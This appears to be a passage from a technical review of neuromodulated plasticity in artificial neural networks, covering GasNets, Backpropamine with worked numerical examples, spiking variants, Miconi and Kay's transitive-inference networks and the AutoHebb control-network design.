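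*Neuronal Plasticity and Temporal Adaptivity* (Smith, Husbands and colleagues, 2002) analysed evolved controllers and attributed this advantage to timing. A gas that builds up and fades over several steps can smooth out noisy input or switch the network from one stable pattern of activity to another, and evolution can easily adjust the gas's speed. Controllers with gas also re-evolved faster when the researchers changed the environment, which supports this explanation. Space may have contributed little to the advantage. *Preliminary Investigations on the Evolvability of a Non spatial GasNet Model* (Vargas, Di Paolo and Husbands, 2007) removed the units' positions in space, and successful behaviour evolved in fewer evaluations than when the units had positions.

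Unlike the summer and winter signals, the gas is self-generated, since units release it in response to activity or gas within the network. But it doesn't control plasticity in the sense used here, because the weights don't change. A GasNet can respond differently to the same input from one moment to the next, but the difference lasts only as long as the gas does.

### Later networks

Diffusion can also carry a learning signal to units that would otherwise receive none. In *Diffusion of neuromodulators for temporal credit assignment*, Barretto-Bittar, Levina and colleagues (2026) placed simulated neurons on a grid and gave them only a tenth of the possible feedback connections, so most neurons received no direct information about the network's error. At each step, the error signal in each grid cell shrinks, to 75% of its value in the main experiments, and then spreads evenly over that cell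 and its eight neighbours, so a signal of 1 leaves about 0.083 in each of the nine cells. Each connection's weight changes by the local signal times the connection's eligibility trace.

Diffusion improved learning on all three of the tasks that Barretto-Bittar and colleagues tested, including one that required judging whether two cues separated by a delay were the same. Which neurons received the diffused signal mattered much less. When the researchers shuffled the neurons' positions on the diffusion grid, so that the signal spread regardless of the wiring, the networks learned about as well. In Velez and Clune's networks, a signal that crossed into the wrong region would have brought the forgetting back, but Barretto-Bittar's networks each learned only one task and had no earlier one to protect. The signal again comes from outside the network, as the error on the task.

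Other researchers have replaced diffusion with a separate controller that computes the signals. In *Neuromodulated Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), an evolved controller adjusts each layer's learning parameters using information about that layer's neurons. In *Learning to Continually Learn*, Beaulieu, Frati and colleagues (2020) trained a second network to gate the activity of the first, which indirectly controls the first network's plasticity. This let the system learn as many as 600 classes in sequence. In *NeuMoSync* (Razavi Rohani, Khajavi and colleagues, 2026), the controller receives the current input, each neuron's position in the network and a running average of the neuron's past activity. It then sets how the neuron responds and how much it relies on older, slowly averaged weights.

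*Volume Transmission Implements Context Factorization to Target Online Credit Assignment* (Bull, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a network that drives its own sources. Its network releases simulated neuromodulators whose concentrations scale both the effect of its connections and how much learning changes them. The same signal therefore combines the role of the gas in a GasNet with that of the point sources in Velez and Clune's work. After training on many tasks, the networks had formed modules, and their cells had specialised according to the modulators they released. In tasks with rewards, the concentrations came to encode the current context and the reward prediction error.

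## Backpropamine: training the modulatory signal by gradient descent

Gradient descent can train networks with millions of weights because it computes a slope for each one, whereas evolution gets only a single score from each lifetime. To train a modulatory signal this way, a researcher has to include it in the calculation that leads from the network's weights to its error, and every step in that calculation must have a usable slope. Miconi, Rawal and colleagues did this for networks that compute their own signal in *Backpropamine* (2020), first presented at a conference in 2019. On one task, only the networks with a modulatory signal learned at all, but on a language task, the signal improved predictions by less than 2%.

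### Plasticity that gradient descent can train

Backpropamine extends differentiable plasticity, the 2018 method behind the maze agent that memorised where its reward was. Each connection has a fixed weight w, a plastic weight H (Miconi's name for it is the Hebbian trace) and a plasticity coefficient α. Together they give

effective weight = w + α × H

The receiving unit computes its activity y from these effective weights, with tanh to keep it within bounds. After each step, H moves part of the way towards the product of y and the sending unit's activity x:

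new H = (1 − η) × H + η × x × y

If α is 0, the connection behaves like an ordinary fixed one, and if w is 0, its strength comes entirely from recent activity. α can also be negative, in which case a rise in H weakens the connection.

Gradient descent adjusts w, α and η between episodes. H starts each episode at zero and changes only during that episode. It continues to do so after training, when w, α and η are fixed. A trained maze agent therefore forgets any reward location it has found when the next episode begins, and keeps only its ability to memorise a new one.

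The effects of α spread through time, which complicates the gradient. A larger α changes y, y changes H on every connection into the same unit, and those plastic weights change y again at later steps. Miconi (2016), in *Learning to learn with backpropagation of Hebbian plasticity*, worked out the gradient by hand and found it fairly simple. The gradient at any step is a direct term plus a weighted sum of the gradients at all earlier steps. Standard software can now compute it automatically.

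One of Miconi's 2016 tests also shows how much the sign of α can matter. The network saw two random patterns with their labels, once each, and then had to label them from memory. Halfway through the episode the labels swapped, and the network saw each pattern once with its new label. Every network that learned this task had negative coefficients on the connections from the patterns, and training failed when Miconi allowed only positive ones. With a positive coefficient, a Hebbian connection reinforces itself, and by the swap the old association is too strong to overwrite in one step. With a negative coefficient, the plastic weight counteracts its own growth and shrinks, so the network can learn the new label.

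By 2018, Miconi and colleagues could train networks with two million weights and coefficients. In a small memory test, a network saw two patterns of 50 bits and then had to restore one of them from a damaged copy. A plastic network with 51 units brought its average error below 0.01 within 2,000 episodes. An LSTM, a widely used recurrent network whose units have gates that control what they store, needed 2,050 units and about 500,000 episodes, and still solved the task imperfectly. Hebbian networks were already known to be good at completing patterns, so this comparison favours them. On Omniglot, a standard test in which a network has to recognise a handwritten character after a single example, the plastic network scored 98.3%, while most rival methods scored between 97% and 99%.

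Giving each connection its own α also improved performance. When all connections shared a single trained coefficient, the networks did worse at completing images, and their reward in the maze plateaued at a low level.

Separate coefficients let training choose where a network is plastic. They can't choose when, because α and η stay the same throughout an episode.

### Two rules for the signal

Backpropamine first makes a small change to the unmodulated rule. The plastic weight no longer decays, and a hard limit keeps it between −1 and 1:

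new H = clip(H + η × x × y)

where "clip" replaces anything above 1 by 1 and anything below −1 by −1. This worked as well as the earlier rules, or better, on the tasks that Miconi and colleagues tried. It also means that an unmodulated network has no way to pause. With η = 0.1 and a joint activity of 0.4 at every step, H reaches its limit after 25 steps, whether or not anything worth storing has happened.

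The simple version of Backpropamine replaces η with a modulatory signal M that the network computes at every step:

new H = clip(H + M × x × y)

In the two reward tasks, M is one extra output of the network. It is a weighted sum of unit activities passed through tanh, so it lies between −1 and 1. The network in effect sets its own learning rate from moment to moment, and can make it negative.

The retroactive version adds an eligibility trace E to each connection:

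new H = clip(H + M × E)

new E = (1 − η) × E + η × x × y

The parameter η sets how quickly new activity replaces old activity in the trace, and gradient descent trains η along with the other parameters. Miconi and colleagues based this version on the experiments in which dopamine strengthened synapses that had been active about a second earlier.

### One connection, step by step

In this example, a connection has a fixed weight of 0.2 and a coefficient of 0.5, and the trace rate η is 0.5. H and E both start at 0. The two units are active together only at step 0, with a joint activity of 0.4, and M is 0 except at step 2, when it is 0.9.

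| Step | Joint activity | E at this step | M | Retroactive rule adds to H | Simple rule adds to H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0 |

The joint activity leaves a trace of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, which halves to 0.1 by the time the signal arrives. The retroactive rule then adds 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 to H, and the effective weight becomes 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.245. Under the simple rule, the signal multiplies a joint activity of 0, so H stays at 0 and the effective weight stays at 0.2. If M had been −0.9 at step 2, the retroactive rule would have lowered the effective weight to 0.155.

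If the signal of 0.9 had come at step 0 instead, the simple rule would have added 0.36 to H, for an effective weight of 0.38, and the retroactive rule would have added nothing, because the trace only builds up for the next step. If M had stayed at 0.9 throughout, the retroactive rule would have added 0.18, then 0.09, then 0.045 and so on, for the same eventual total of 0.36. The trace spreads the change over later steps, so M can still change H after the event.

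A network with the simple rule can still learn from late rewards if its recurrent connections keep some activity going from the cue until the reward, because M can then multiply that activity.

### How the gradient reaches the signal

Continue the example by one step. At step 3 the sending unit has an activity of 1, and suppose that the error would fall by 2 for each unit of increase in the receiving unit's total input. The training program can then work out how the error depends on M at step 2 by multiplying the slopes along the chain:

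- H rises by 0.1 per unit of M, because E was 0.1.
- The effective weight rises by 0.5 per unit of H, because α is 0.5.
- The receiving unit's total input rises by 1 per unit of weight, because the sending unit's activity is 1.
- The error changes by −2 per unit of input.

The product is −0.1, so a slightly higher M at step 2 would have lowered the error. M is a weighted sum of activities passed through tanh, so the chain rule also gives the gradient for the weights that produce M. The program adjusts those weights so that M will be slightly higher in similar circumstances.

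This is one connection's contribution at one later step. M reaches every plastic connection, about 40,000 in a layer of 200 fully connected units, and the program adds up their contributions over the rest of the episode. Some will push M up and others down. Under the simple rule, the connection in the example contributes nothing, because the first slope in its chain is the joint activity at step 2, which is 0. A connection whose plastic weight is stuck at its limit also contributes nothing, as long as small changes in M leave it there.

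In the reward tasks, part of the chain runs through the environment, which has no gradient, so Miconi and colleagues used A2C, a standard reinforcement-learning method. The network has another output that predicts future reward, and training makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than predicted. The gradient passes from the action's probability back through the network to M.

This prediction is a separate output from M, and nobody supplied a correct value for M. Gradient descent shaped M only through M's effects on the plastic weights and, through them, on later answers. If M came to resemble a reward or surprise signal, it would be because such a signal improved those answers.

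### Learning which cue brings a reward

The first task resembles a laboratory experiment with animals. At the start of each episode, the program generates four cues, each a random string of 20 bits, and picks one as the target. In each trial, the agent sees two of the cues, one after the other, and then a signal to respond. It should answer 1 if the target was one of the two and 0 if not. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. An episode lasts 200 steps, enough for about 15 trials, and a varying number of blank steps keeps the agent from relying on fixed timing.

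A single trial rarely reveals which cue is the target. Suppose the agent sees cues A and B, answers 1 and gets a reward. Either cue could be the target, and the agent needs another trial, perhaps with A and C, to find out which. It also has to remember what the cues look like, since it has never seen them before, and the reward arrives after both cues have gone.

Miconi and colleagues trained each kind of recurrent network ten times, with 200 units per network. The networks received the current cue, the time elapsed, their previous answer and the reward for it. Both versions with a modulatory signal learned the task, but the networks with unmodulated plasticity or no plasticity failed.

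This is a better comparison than the one in the evolved maze networks, where every connection in the constantly plastic networks had to follow the same rule. Here each connection in the unmodulated networks had its own trained coefficient, so training could already determine which connections were plastic. The modulated networks could also change the amount and direction of plasticity during an episode, which seems to have been decisive on this task.

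Networks without M could still learn from reward on an easier version of the task. In an earlier experiment, Miconi and colleagues used the same four cues in every episode (1000, 0100, 0010 and 0001) and changed only which one was the target. Unmodulated networks learned this version, though somewhat more slowly than modulated ones. As with the single-neuron bee, a network can learn from reward that it receives only as an ordinary input.

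Miconi and colleagues suggest that modulation helps most when a network has to memorise complex new cues together with their link to reward. The results fit that, but the harder version of the task has both longer cues and new cues in each episode. A test with 20-bit cues that never changed would have shown whether length alone causes trouble for unmodulated networks. I suspect novelty matters more, since a network can learn to recognise fixed cues during training but has to store new ones in its plastic weights.

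### Finding a reward in a maze

The second task is similar to the 2018 maze task, in which the agent has to keep returning to a hidden reward. The maze is 9 by 9 squares, with a fixed, regular grid of walls, and an episode lasts 200 steps. The agent receives only the contents of the 3 by 3 squares around it, its last action and its last reward.

The maze networks had 100 units, and each kind was run nine times. Both modulated versions collected more reward than the unmodulated one, and the difference between simple modulation and no modulation was statistically significant (p < 0.05) at some points on the learning curve. The 2018 work had already shown that plastic networks can learn this kind of maze without modulation, so the signal improved performance on a task that was learnable without it.

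Networks might also get some of that improvement without a signal. Garcia Rodriguez, Guo and Moraitis (2022), in *Short-Term Plasticity Neurons Learning to Learn and Forget*, gave every connection two trained numbers that stay fixed during an episode, one for how fast its plastic weight grows and one for how fast it fades. Their networks outperformed differentiable plasticity on several tasks, including the maze. The 2018 rule used one η, shared by the whole network, to set both learning and forgetting, and the plastic weights in Backpropamine's unmodulated networks didn't fade at all. A modulatory signal can erase old changes by turning negative, so part of its advantage in the maze could come from better forgetting.

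### Predicting the next word

The third task has no rewards. The network predicts each next word in text from the Penn Treebank, a collection of about a million words that researchers long used as a benchmark. The usual score is perplexity, and lower is better. A perplexity of 100 means that the network is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely words.

Miconi and colleagues added plasticity to a small LSTM with 4.8 million trainable parameters and a large one with 24.2 million. They made the plastic networks slightly smaller to offset the parameters that plasticity adds. For the small model, they put equal effort into tuning each of the four kinds of network, then ran each kind 16 times. For the large model, they ran each kind five times and tried only the simple rule.

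| Network | Test perplexity |
|---|---|
| Small, no plasticity | 104.26 ± 0.22 |
| Small, unmodulated plasticity | 103.80 ± 0.25 |
| Small, simple modulation | 102.65 ± 0.30 |
| Small, retroactive modulation | 102.48 ± 0.28 |
| Large, no plasticity | 62.48 (range 62.40 to 62.60) |
| Large, simple modulation | 61.44 (range 61.37 to 61.68) |

The gains are real but small. In the large model, the worst modulated run beat the best run without plasticity. In the small model, perplexity fell from 104.26 to 102.48, or about 1.7%, so the average probability given to the correct word rose from roughly 0.96% to 0.98%. Adding the modulatory signal accounted for 1.15 points of that drop, plasticity itself for 0.46, and the eligibility traces for 0.17, which could be due to chance (p = 0.066).

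Ordinary engineering improved the small model almost six times as much as modulated plasticity did. A similar model scored 114.5 in *Recurrent Neural Network Regularization* (2014). With better settings and a penalty on large weights, Miconi and colleagues reduced the score to 104.26 before adding any plasticity.

The large model came from *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (Merity, Keskar and Socher, 2017), where it reached a perplexity of 57.3. Miconi and colleagues left out one of its main techniques, which disables random recurrent weights during training, and used smaller batches of text to save computing power. Both of their large networks therefore scored worse than the original. Merity and colleagues also tried adding a cache, which stores the network's recent internal states and uses them to predict words that have come up before. The cache needed no training of its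 own and lowered perplexity from 57.3 to 52.8. Like plastic weights, it keeps a record of the recent text, and it lowered perplexity more than four times as much as they did, though from a different starting point.

The language-modelling result is now out of date. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports a perplexity of 20.50 on the same benchmark for GPT-3, a far larger model that was not trained specifically for it. The experiment is still somewhat useful as a test of modulation. The small unmodulated network already had a separately trained learning rate for each plastic connection, yet adding a signal that varied over time improved performance. The task had no rewards, so a modulatory signal can be useful without representing reward.

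The language networks also offer some evidence on how much of a network one signal should control. Each LSTM layer had its own modulatory unit, which received input from the whole layer. Trained weights then scaled its output separately for each plastic connection in the small model, and for each unit in the large one. The signal therefore changed all the learning rates in a layer at once, but by different amounts, and it could raise some while lowering others. In preliminary experiments on the small model, Miconi and colleagues also tried one modulatory unit for the whole network and a separate one for every LSTM unit. Both variants did worse than one unit per layer, so they dropped them. The evidence is limited because they didn't publish scores for these variants and the model had only two layers.

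### Signals that differed from run to run

Miconi and colleagues recorded the modulatory signal M during the cue task and plotted it alongside the reward at each step. The plots show one trial from each of eight successful runs, four with the simple rule and four with the retroactive rule.

M responded to reward in all of these networks, but the response varied. In one run with the retroactive rule, M tended to be negative after a positive reward and positive after a negative one. In one run with the simple rule, it tended to do the opposite. M often turned negative on the step just after the reward, especially under the simple rule. In two of the retroactive runs, it jumped to a high positive value after the reward and then fell to a strongly negative one.

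The equations allow M's response to reward to reverse between runs, though this may seem strange for a signal named after dopamine. Reversing the sign of M at every step in a trained network only requires reversing the weights that produce it. Every plastic weight H then changes sign. If every α changes sign too, α × H stays the same, so the new network behaves exactly like the original, although M falls after a reward in one and rises in the other. In the code that Miconi and colleagues published in 2018, the coefficients start at random values on either side of zero, so training is equally likely to produce either version.

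The sign of M is therefore as ambiguous here as in the evolved maze networks. Within a single network, M could still differ consistently between good and bad outcomes, but an observer would have to compare M with the rewards to check.

A change of sign can't account for all the variety, since the timing differed too. The retroactive rule suggests one possible use for a positive pulse followed by a negative one. Suppose M is 1 at one step and −1 at the next. The first pulse adds the trace E to the plastic weight, and the second subtracts the trace as it stands one step later. What remains is

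η × (E − x × y)

where E is the trace at the first pulse and x × y the joint activity at that step. The pair of pulses therefore stores recent joint activity and subtracts whatever is happening as the reward comes in. That would be a sensible way to link a reward to an earlier cue without also storing the network's response to the reward itself.

Such a pair also keeps the average of M near zero. If M is positive on average, the plastic weights drift as they would under ordinary Hebbian learning, whatever the rewards. Miconi and colleagues describe this interference as a known problem for such learning rules. We don't know whether the trained networks used their pulses for either purpose, because nobody tested the effect of altering them, and eight trials are too few to show which patterns are typical. Miconi and colleagues left the mechanism for future work, and a later study of relational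 learning decoded a trained signal in much more detail.

### Spiking networks

Most neurons in the brain communicate through spikes, which are brief all-or-nothing pulses. A spike has no useful slope for gradient descent, because a small change in a neuron's input usually has no effect and occasionally makes a spike appear or vanish. In *SpikePropamine*, Schmidgall, Ashkanazy and colleagues (2021) used a smooth substitute for the slope during training, a common technique for spiking networks. This let them train plasticity and modulation in these networks much as Backpropamine does in ordinary ones. The modulatory signal is more local, though, because each neuron in a layer has its own, which is a trained weighted sum of the firing rates in that layer.

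In the first task, a simulated rodent runs down a corridor past seven cues on its left and right, and after a delay has to turn towards the side that had more. The networks had no recurrent connections, so they couldn't keep a count by feeding their activity back into themselves. Networks with fixed weights failed the task. Plastic weights were enough to solve it without modulation, but modulation let the networks reach a solution about 50 training iterations sooner.

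Unmodulated plasticity was enough here but not in Backpropamine's cue task, probably because the rodent's rule is always the same. The network only has to remember the cues until it turns, whereas in Backpropamine's task it has to find out from rewards which cue is the target in each episode.

The second task was to make a simulated two-legged robot run. Modulated and unmodulated networks learned it about equally well. Both coped better than fixed-weight networks when the researchers changed the friction in the robot's joints or added noise to its movements, but not when they added noise to its sensory input. Schmidgall and Hays (2023) later used the same general approach in *Meta-SpikePropamine* to train three-factor rules from neuroscience in spiking networks.

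While the robot ran, its modulatory signals fluctuated within a steady range. When it flipped onto its back and its sensory input stopped, the fluctuations almost stopped too. The signals in these networks are weighted sums of firing rates, so they would flatten out whenever the firing stopped changing, whatever the reason, though a similar change in an animal might look like a response to being helpless.

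## What a trained signal does during relational learning

The modulatory signals in Backpropamine's cue task differed from run to run, and nobody worked out what they did. Miconi and Kay (2025), in *Neural mechanisms of relational learning and fast knowledge reassembly*, trained similar networks on a task with very short trials, which let them follow the signal step by step. In the network they analysed most closely, the signal played different roles at two moments in each trial. At one moment it depended on whether the network had answered correctly, and at the other it was negative whether the answer was right or wrong.

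### Working out an order from pairs

Suppose eight pictures have a hidden order, A > B > C > D > E > F > G > H, where ">" means "is the right choice over". A learner sees two pictures at a time, picks one and finds out whether it was right. At first it sees only neighbours, such as B with C or F with G. Later it sees C with F for the first time. Choosing C is a transitive inference, because C > F follows from C > D, D > E and E > F. Researchers have observed this ability in people, monkeys, rodents, birds and insects.

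List linking is harder. The learner first learns A > B > C > D and, separately, E > F > G > H, with no information about how the two lists relate. Then it sees D with E a few times and learns that D > E. This implies that every picture in the first list ranks above every picture in the second, so B ranks above F, although neither was in the new pair. Monkeys and people can draw this conclusion quickly.

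List linking is a problem for a three-factor rule because the rule changes only connections whose units have recently been active. When D and E are on the screen, the input does not activate the units that represent C or F, but the learner has to revise the ranks of C and F too.

### The network and its trials

The network has 200 units, all connected to one another. As in Backpropamine, every connection has a fixed weight, a plastic weight and its own plasticity coefficient. In each episode, the program generates new items (random 15-bit strings) and gives them an order. The network then gets 20 training trials with neighbouring pairs and 10 test trials with any pair.

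A trial has four steps:

1. The network receives two items at once.
2. It answers "item 1" or "item 2".
3. It receives a reward, 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one.
4. It receives neither items nor reward, which gives it a short delay before the next trial.

Miconi and Kay chose the shortest trial length at which training still worked. They also cleared the network's activity and eligibility traces at the start of every trial, so only the plastic weights could carry information from one trial to the next.

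The reward is only an extra input and has no built-in effect on any weight. The network computes the modulatory signal m from its own activity, and m reaches all the plastic connections at once. In Miconi's published code for *Meta-training plastic networks for transitive inference*, m is the difference between two tanh units, multiplied by a trained number. The network can therefore hold m steadily at 0 by pushing both units to the same extreme.

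Training between episodes works as in Backpropamine's reward tasks, with rewards in the test trials counting four times as much as those in the training trials. Miconi and Kay repeated the whole training process 30 times, with 30,000 episodes per run. The network reached high performance in 28 runs and settled at a lower level in the other two.

### A trace with almost no memory

The plasticity rule is close to Backpropamine's retroactive version, in which the signal multiplies an eligibility trace. Training consistently moved η, the rate at which new activity replaces old activity in the trace, close to 1. The trace then keeps almost nothing except the latest product, and the rule becomes

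change in H at step t ≈ m(t) × y(t − 1) × x(t − 2)

where H is the plastic weight, y the receiving unit's total input and x the sending unit's activity.

At step 3, m therefore multiplies the link between activity at steps 1 and 2, and at step 4 it multiplies the link between activity at steps 2 and 3. The plastic weights can't change at steps 1 and 2, because the traces are still empty.

The items are in the input only at step 1, but most of the change in their ranks happens at step 4, after the trace of activity from step 1 has faded. The trained networks bridge this gap by reactivating their representations of the items. Training could instead have lengthened the trace by lowering η.

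### How the network represents rank

To find out where the network stores the order, Miconi and Kay showed it each item alone after the training trials and measured how closely its activity at step 2 lined up with the weights that produce the answer. The alignment was strongly positive for A and strongly negative for H, with the other items in order between them. The plastic weights had in effect placed each item on a line, the decision axis.

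The network compares the two items in a pair by subtraction. The input weights for item 1 are roughly the negative of those for item 2, with a correlation of about −0.9, so showing C as item 1 and F as item 2 produces roughly C's pattern minus F's. One pass through the recurrent connections turns this into C's position minus F's position. If the result is positive, the network tends to choose item 1.

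Suppose C is at 0.3, D at 0.1 and F at −0.3. C and F differ by 0.6, and the network chooses C even if the two have never appeared together. C and D differ by only 0.2, so a small error in either position is more likely to reverse the answer. Once the network has learned the right positions, which is the difficult part, transitive inference needs no further reasoning.

### At step 3, linking the items

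When the reward arrives at step 3, m is negative whether the answer was right or wrong. Miconi and Kay traced this to what happens at step 2.

At step 2, the network's activity contains the answer and also a second version of each of the two items, in a different code from the one at step 1. The network produces these recoded versions even in the first trial of an episode, before any plastic weight has changed, so gradient descent must have built this ability into the fixed weights.

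The signal at step 3 links each item's original pattern to the recoded version of its partner. After a trial with D and E, either one on its own will bring back the other, which Miconi and Kay call reinstatement. The signal does not need to depend on reward, because the link should form after any trial with neighbours, and D and E are neighbours whether or not the network chose correctly.

The signal m does need a consistent sign, and *An active neural mechanism for relational learning and fast knowledge reassembly* (Miconi and Kay, 2023), an earlier version of the work, explains why it is negative. Suppose D is item 1 and E is item 2. D enters with a plus sign and E with a minus sign, and their recoded versions keep those signs. The Hebbian product for the link from D to the recoded E is therefore 1 × −1 = −1. If m were positive, the network would store this negative link, and D would later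 bring back E with the wrong sign, so the network would move the two items in opposite directions when it should move them together. A negative m makes the link positive, so the items move together.

The signal at step 3 also starts negative and rises gradually over an episode, possibly because the later trials include distant pairs such as A with G. Linking those as if they were neighbours would spread corrections to the wrong items.

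### At step 4, correcting the ranks

One step after the reward, m does depend on the outcome. It is strongly negative after a wrong answer and positive or close to 0 after a correct one.

By step 4, the network has produced both patterns it needs. Activity at step 2 contained the recoded items, including neighbours linked to them in earlier trials. Activity at step 3 contained a recoded version of the decision axis, whose sign matches the network's answer. The signal at step 4 multiplies the link between the two patterns, which moves the items along the axis.

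The recoding made reinstatement hard to find. Miconi and Kay looked for the original item patterns after step 1 and found none. They reasoned that, because the connections differ in how plastic they are, the pattern that produces the right weight changes need not resemble the item itself. They calculated that pattern for each item and found it at step 2 with the right sign, though its correlation with the item's original pattern was below 0.1 in magnitude. A neuroscientist who searched a brain for a repeat of the original activity could miss reinstatement in the same way.

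### One trial with D and E

Miconi and Kay picked out episodes in which D and E first appeared together in trial 20, the last training trial. Until then, D had always been the lower item in its pairs and E the higher. D therefore had a low position on the axis and E a high one, the reverse of their true order.

At step 1, the network receives D as item 1 and E as item 2. At step 2, it subtracts E's high position from D's low one, gets a strongly negative result and confidently chooses E. This first answer is always wrong. Meanwhile, the recoded D and E appear with opposite signs. The network linked C with D and F with E in earlier trials, so C appears with D's sign and F with E's. B and G also appear, but more weakly.

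The reward of −1 arrives at step 3. The negative signal links D with E for future trials and changes their ranks only slightly. The recoded decision axis appears with a negative sign because the network chose item 2.

At step 4, m is strongly negative. The following example illustrates its effect with made-up values, where m = −2 and the neighbours are reinstated at half strength.

| Item | Recoded item at step 2 | Decision axis at step 3 | Product | Product × m = change in position |
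|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | +1 |
| D | 1 | −1 | −1 | +2 |
| E | −1 | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| F | −0.5 | −1 | 0.5 | −1 |

C and D move up and E and F move down, as they should. Miconi and Kay's measurements show the same pattern. They froze the plastic weights after each step, presented each item alone and recorded its position. Step 4 produced most of the change, and it moved C and F as well as D and E.

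If the network had correctly chosen D, the decision axis would have been positive at step 3. A positive m would then have moved the items in the same directions as in the table, and an m of 0 would not have moved them.

Two further checks support this account. When the network had never seen C with D before trial 20, D, E and F moved but C did not. Likewise, F did not move if the network had never seen E with F. Across 2,000 episodes, items that the network reinstated more strongly also moved further. Miconi and Kay then wrote the procedure as a simple program without a neural network, and it also learned suitable positions. This confirms that the procedure is sufficient for the task, but the network may do other things as well.

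### Comparison with monkeys and people

To test list linking, Miconi and Kay gave the trained network ten trials with pairs from ABCD, ten with pairs from EFGH, four with D and E, and then one test trial with any pair. The network combined the lists into a single order, although its training had not targeted list linking.

After linking, it also made mistakes like those of macaques in a 1996 experiment, doing poorly on the pairs next to the new one, especially C with D. The example above suggests that this happens because D moves up further than C, which narrows the gap between them and can even reverse their order.

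In a control test, the network got one trial with E and F instead of the four with D and E, so it had no information about which list came first. It then did far worse than chance on pairs such as C and E when scored by the combined order. It chose E because E is at the top of its list, while C is near the bottom of the other. That choice is reasonable given the information available, and animals also carry an item's rank over from one list to another.

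With a single list, the network did better on distant pairs than on close ones, as people and monkeys do. It therefore scored lowest on adjacent pairs, the only ones it had trained on in that episode. It also did better on pairs that included A or H, as subjects in experiments commonly do. Showing one pair repeatedly disrupts some models of transitive inference, but not this network or living subjects.

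At the time, Miconi and Kay knew of no other neural model that reproduced all of these results. The match makes the mechanism a plausible account of what brains do, but different mechanisms can produce the same errors. For instance, almost any scheme that places items on a line and compares their noisy positions will produce the effect of distance.

### Two networks whose signal followed reward

The networks in the two lower-performing runs used a more familiar solution. Their signal depended strongly on reward at step 3, when the reward arrived. The rule then links the items at step 1 with the answer at step 2, so these networks adjusted that link directly according to the outcome. After the first several trials, they learned only from wrong answers.

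This is the ordinary use of a three-factor rule, with reward controlling the third factor, and it was enough for passable transitive inference. A mistake on the pair A and B pushes A up and B down, and a mistake on B and C pushes B back up and C down. Over many trials, the items can spread out in roughly the right order, so the network can compare any two of them.

However, these networks failed at list linking. A trial with D and E changed only the positions of D and E, because the networks did not recall C or F. Miconi and Kay call this solution passive and the more common one active. They note that animal species and individual people also differ in whether they can link lists.

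Both solutions kept appearing when Miconi and Kay varied the experiment, though in different proportions. A trained signal can therefore come to follow reward closely, as many theories of dopamine predict, but the networks with such a signal were the weaker ones in these experiments.

### What the sign of the signal means

In the active network, m is negative at step 3 after both correct and wrong answers, so a negative value does not by itself indicate a mistake. At step 4, m differs between the two cases, so an observer could use its value at that step to tell whether the network had just made a mistake.

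Even then, the sign of m has no fixed meaning, because the network has the same symmetry as Backpropamine. According to a comment in Miconi's code, reversing the signs of both m and all the plasticity coefficients should leave the system unchanged, but m would then be positive after a mistake.

The effect of m also depends on what is active when it arrives. A value of −2 at step 3 would link D with E, while the same value at step 4 raises C and D and lowers E and F. The information about which items to move, and in which direction, comes from the reinstated items and the recoded answer rather than from m, so much of what makes this network effective lies in its activity.

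A simpler source might be able to replace the signal. The trials are so regular that a schedule set in advance, negative at step 3 of every trial and weaker later in the episode, would resemble the signal at that step. The signal at step 4 depends on whether the answer was correct, so no schedule could supply it, but a short rule outside the network, such as "strongly negative after a mistake and 0 otherwise", might come close. Replacing m with the schedule and the rule in a trained network would test how much the network gains from computing its own signal.

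### How far the findings extend

The network is tiny, with 200 units, and its only task is to put items in order. The detailed account comes from one representative network. The other high-performing runs appeared to use a similar solution, but the exact values and timing could differ between them.

The clean division between steps 3 and 4 depends partly on the design of the trials. When Miconi and Kay did not clear the network's activity between trials, the networks consistently learned to process information from the current and previous trials in parallel. This made them harder to analyse, so the published experiments clear the activity. Brain activity is not cleared between trials, and the trials brains face are not divided into four equal steps. Brains also reactivate past experiences, notably in the hippocampus, but this replay often happens spontaneously and outside the task, whereas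 the network reinstates items at a fixed point in every trial.

Later work suggests that recalling absent items is useful in other designs too. *AutoHebb* (Levine, van Dijk and Kay, 2026) trained networks without recurrent connections on the same kind of problem. The simplest network that could link lists needed two sets of plastic weights. One set stored which items had appeared together, which let the network recall items missing from the current trial.

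## AutoHebb: a separate network that decides when to learn

In Miconi and Kay's relational-learning networks, the same 200 units stored the items, compared them and produced the modulatory signal. AutoHebb uses a separate network to produce the signal. Levine and colleagues designed it this way partly to make trained networks easier to analyse, and tested it on ranking items, sorting them into groups, and learning both tasks in succession. With two modulatory signals, AutoHebb had a higher average score than every other method they tried. It is less clear how much of this depends on the network computing the signal for itself, since a fixed rule that makes the network learn only from its mistakes was enough for ranking.

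### The main network and the control network

The main network answers the questions. It is feedforward, so activity passes through its layers once, from input to answer. As in Backpropamine, each plastic connection has a fixed weight W, a plastic weight P and a plasticity coefficient A, and its effective weight is W + A × P. The last hidden layer produces an answer between 0 and 1, where a value near 0 means "item 1" and a value near 1 means "item 2".

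The control network then receives the activity of that last hidden layer, along with a feedback value from the environment: 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. From these it computes a single number m between −1 and 1, and every plastic weight in the main network changes accordingly:

new P = λ × P + η × m × x × y

This is the three-factor rule with one addition, λ, which sets how much of the old plastic weight is kept. In most of the experiments λ was 1, so the plastic weights did not decay.

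The rule has no eligibility trace. A whole trial takes one pass through the network, so x and y are still available when the feedback arrives. The single pass makes the network simpler to analyse, but it removes the problem of delayed rewards that traces are meant to solve.

The control network's own weights don't change during an episode, and it keeps no record of earlier trials. Its signal can therefore depend on the past only through the main network's activity, which the plastic weights have altered.

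### Training the two networks together

As in the earlier systems, an outer loop of gradient descent shapes the parts that stay fixed during an episode:

1. The program sets all plastic weights to 0 and generates new items, each a random string of 100 values that are either 1 or −1.
2. On each trial, the main network answers, the control network computes m, and the plastic weights change.
3. The program compares the answers with the correct ones and works out how the error depends on the fixed weights, the plasticity coefficients, the learning rate and the weights of the control network.
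4. It adjusts all of these slightly and starts another episode, for up to 100,000 episodes.

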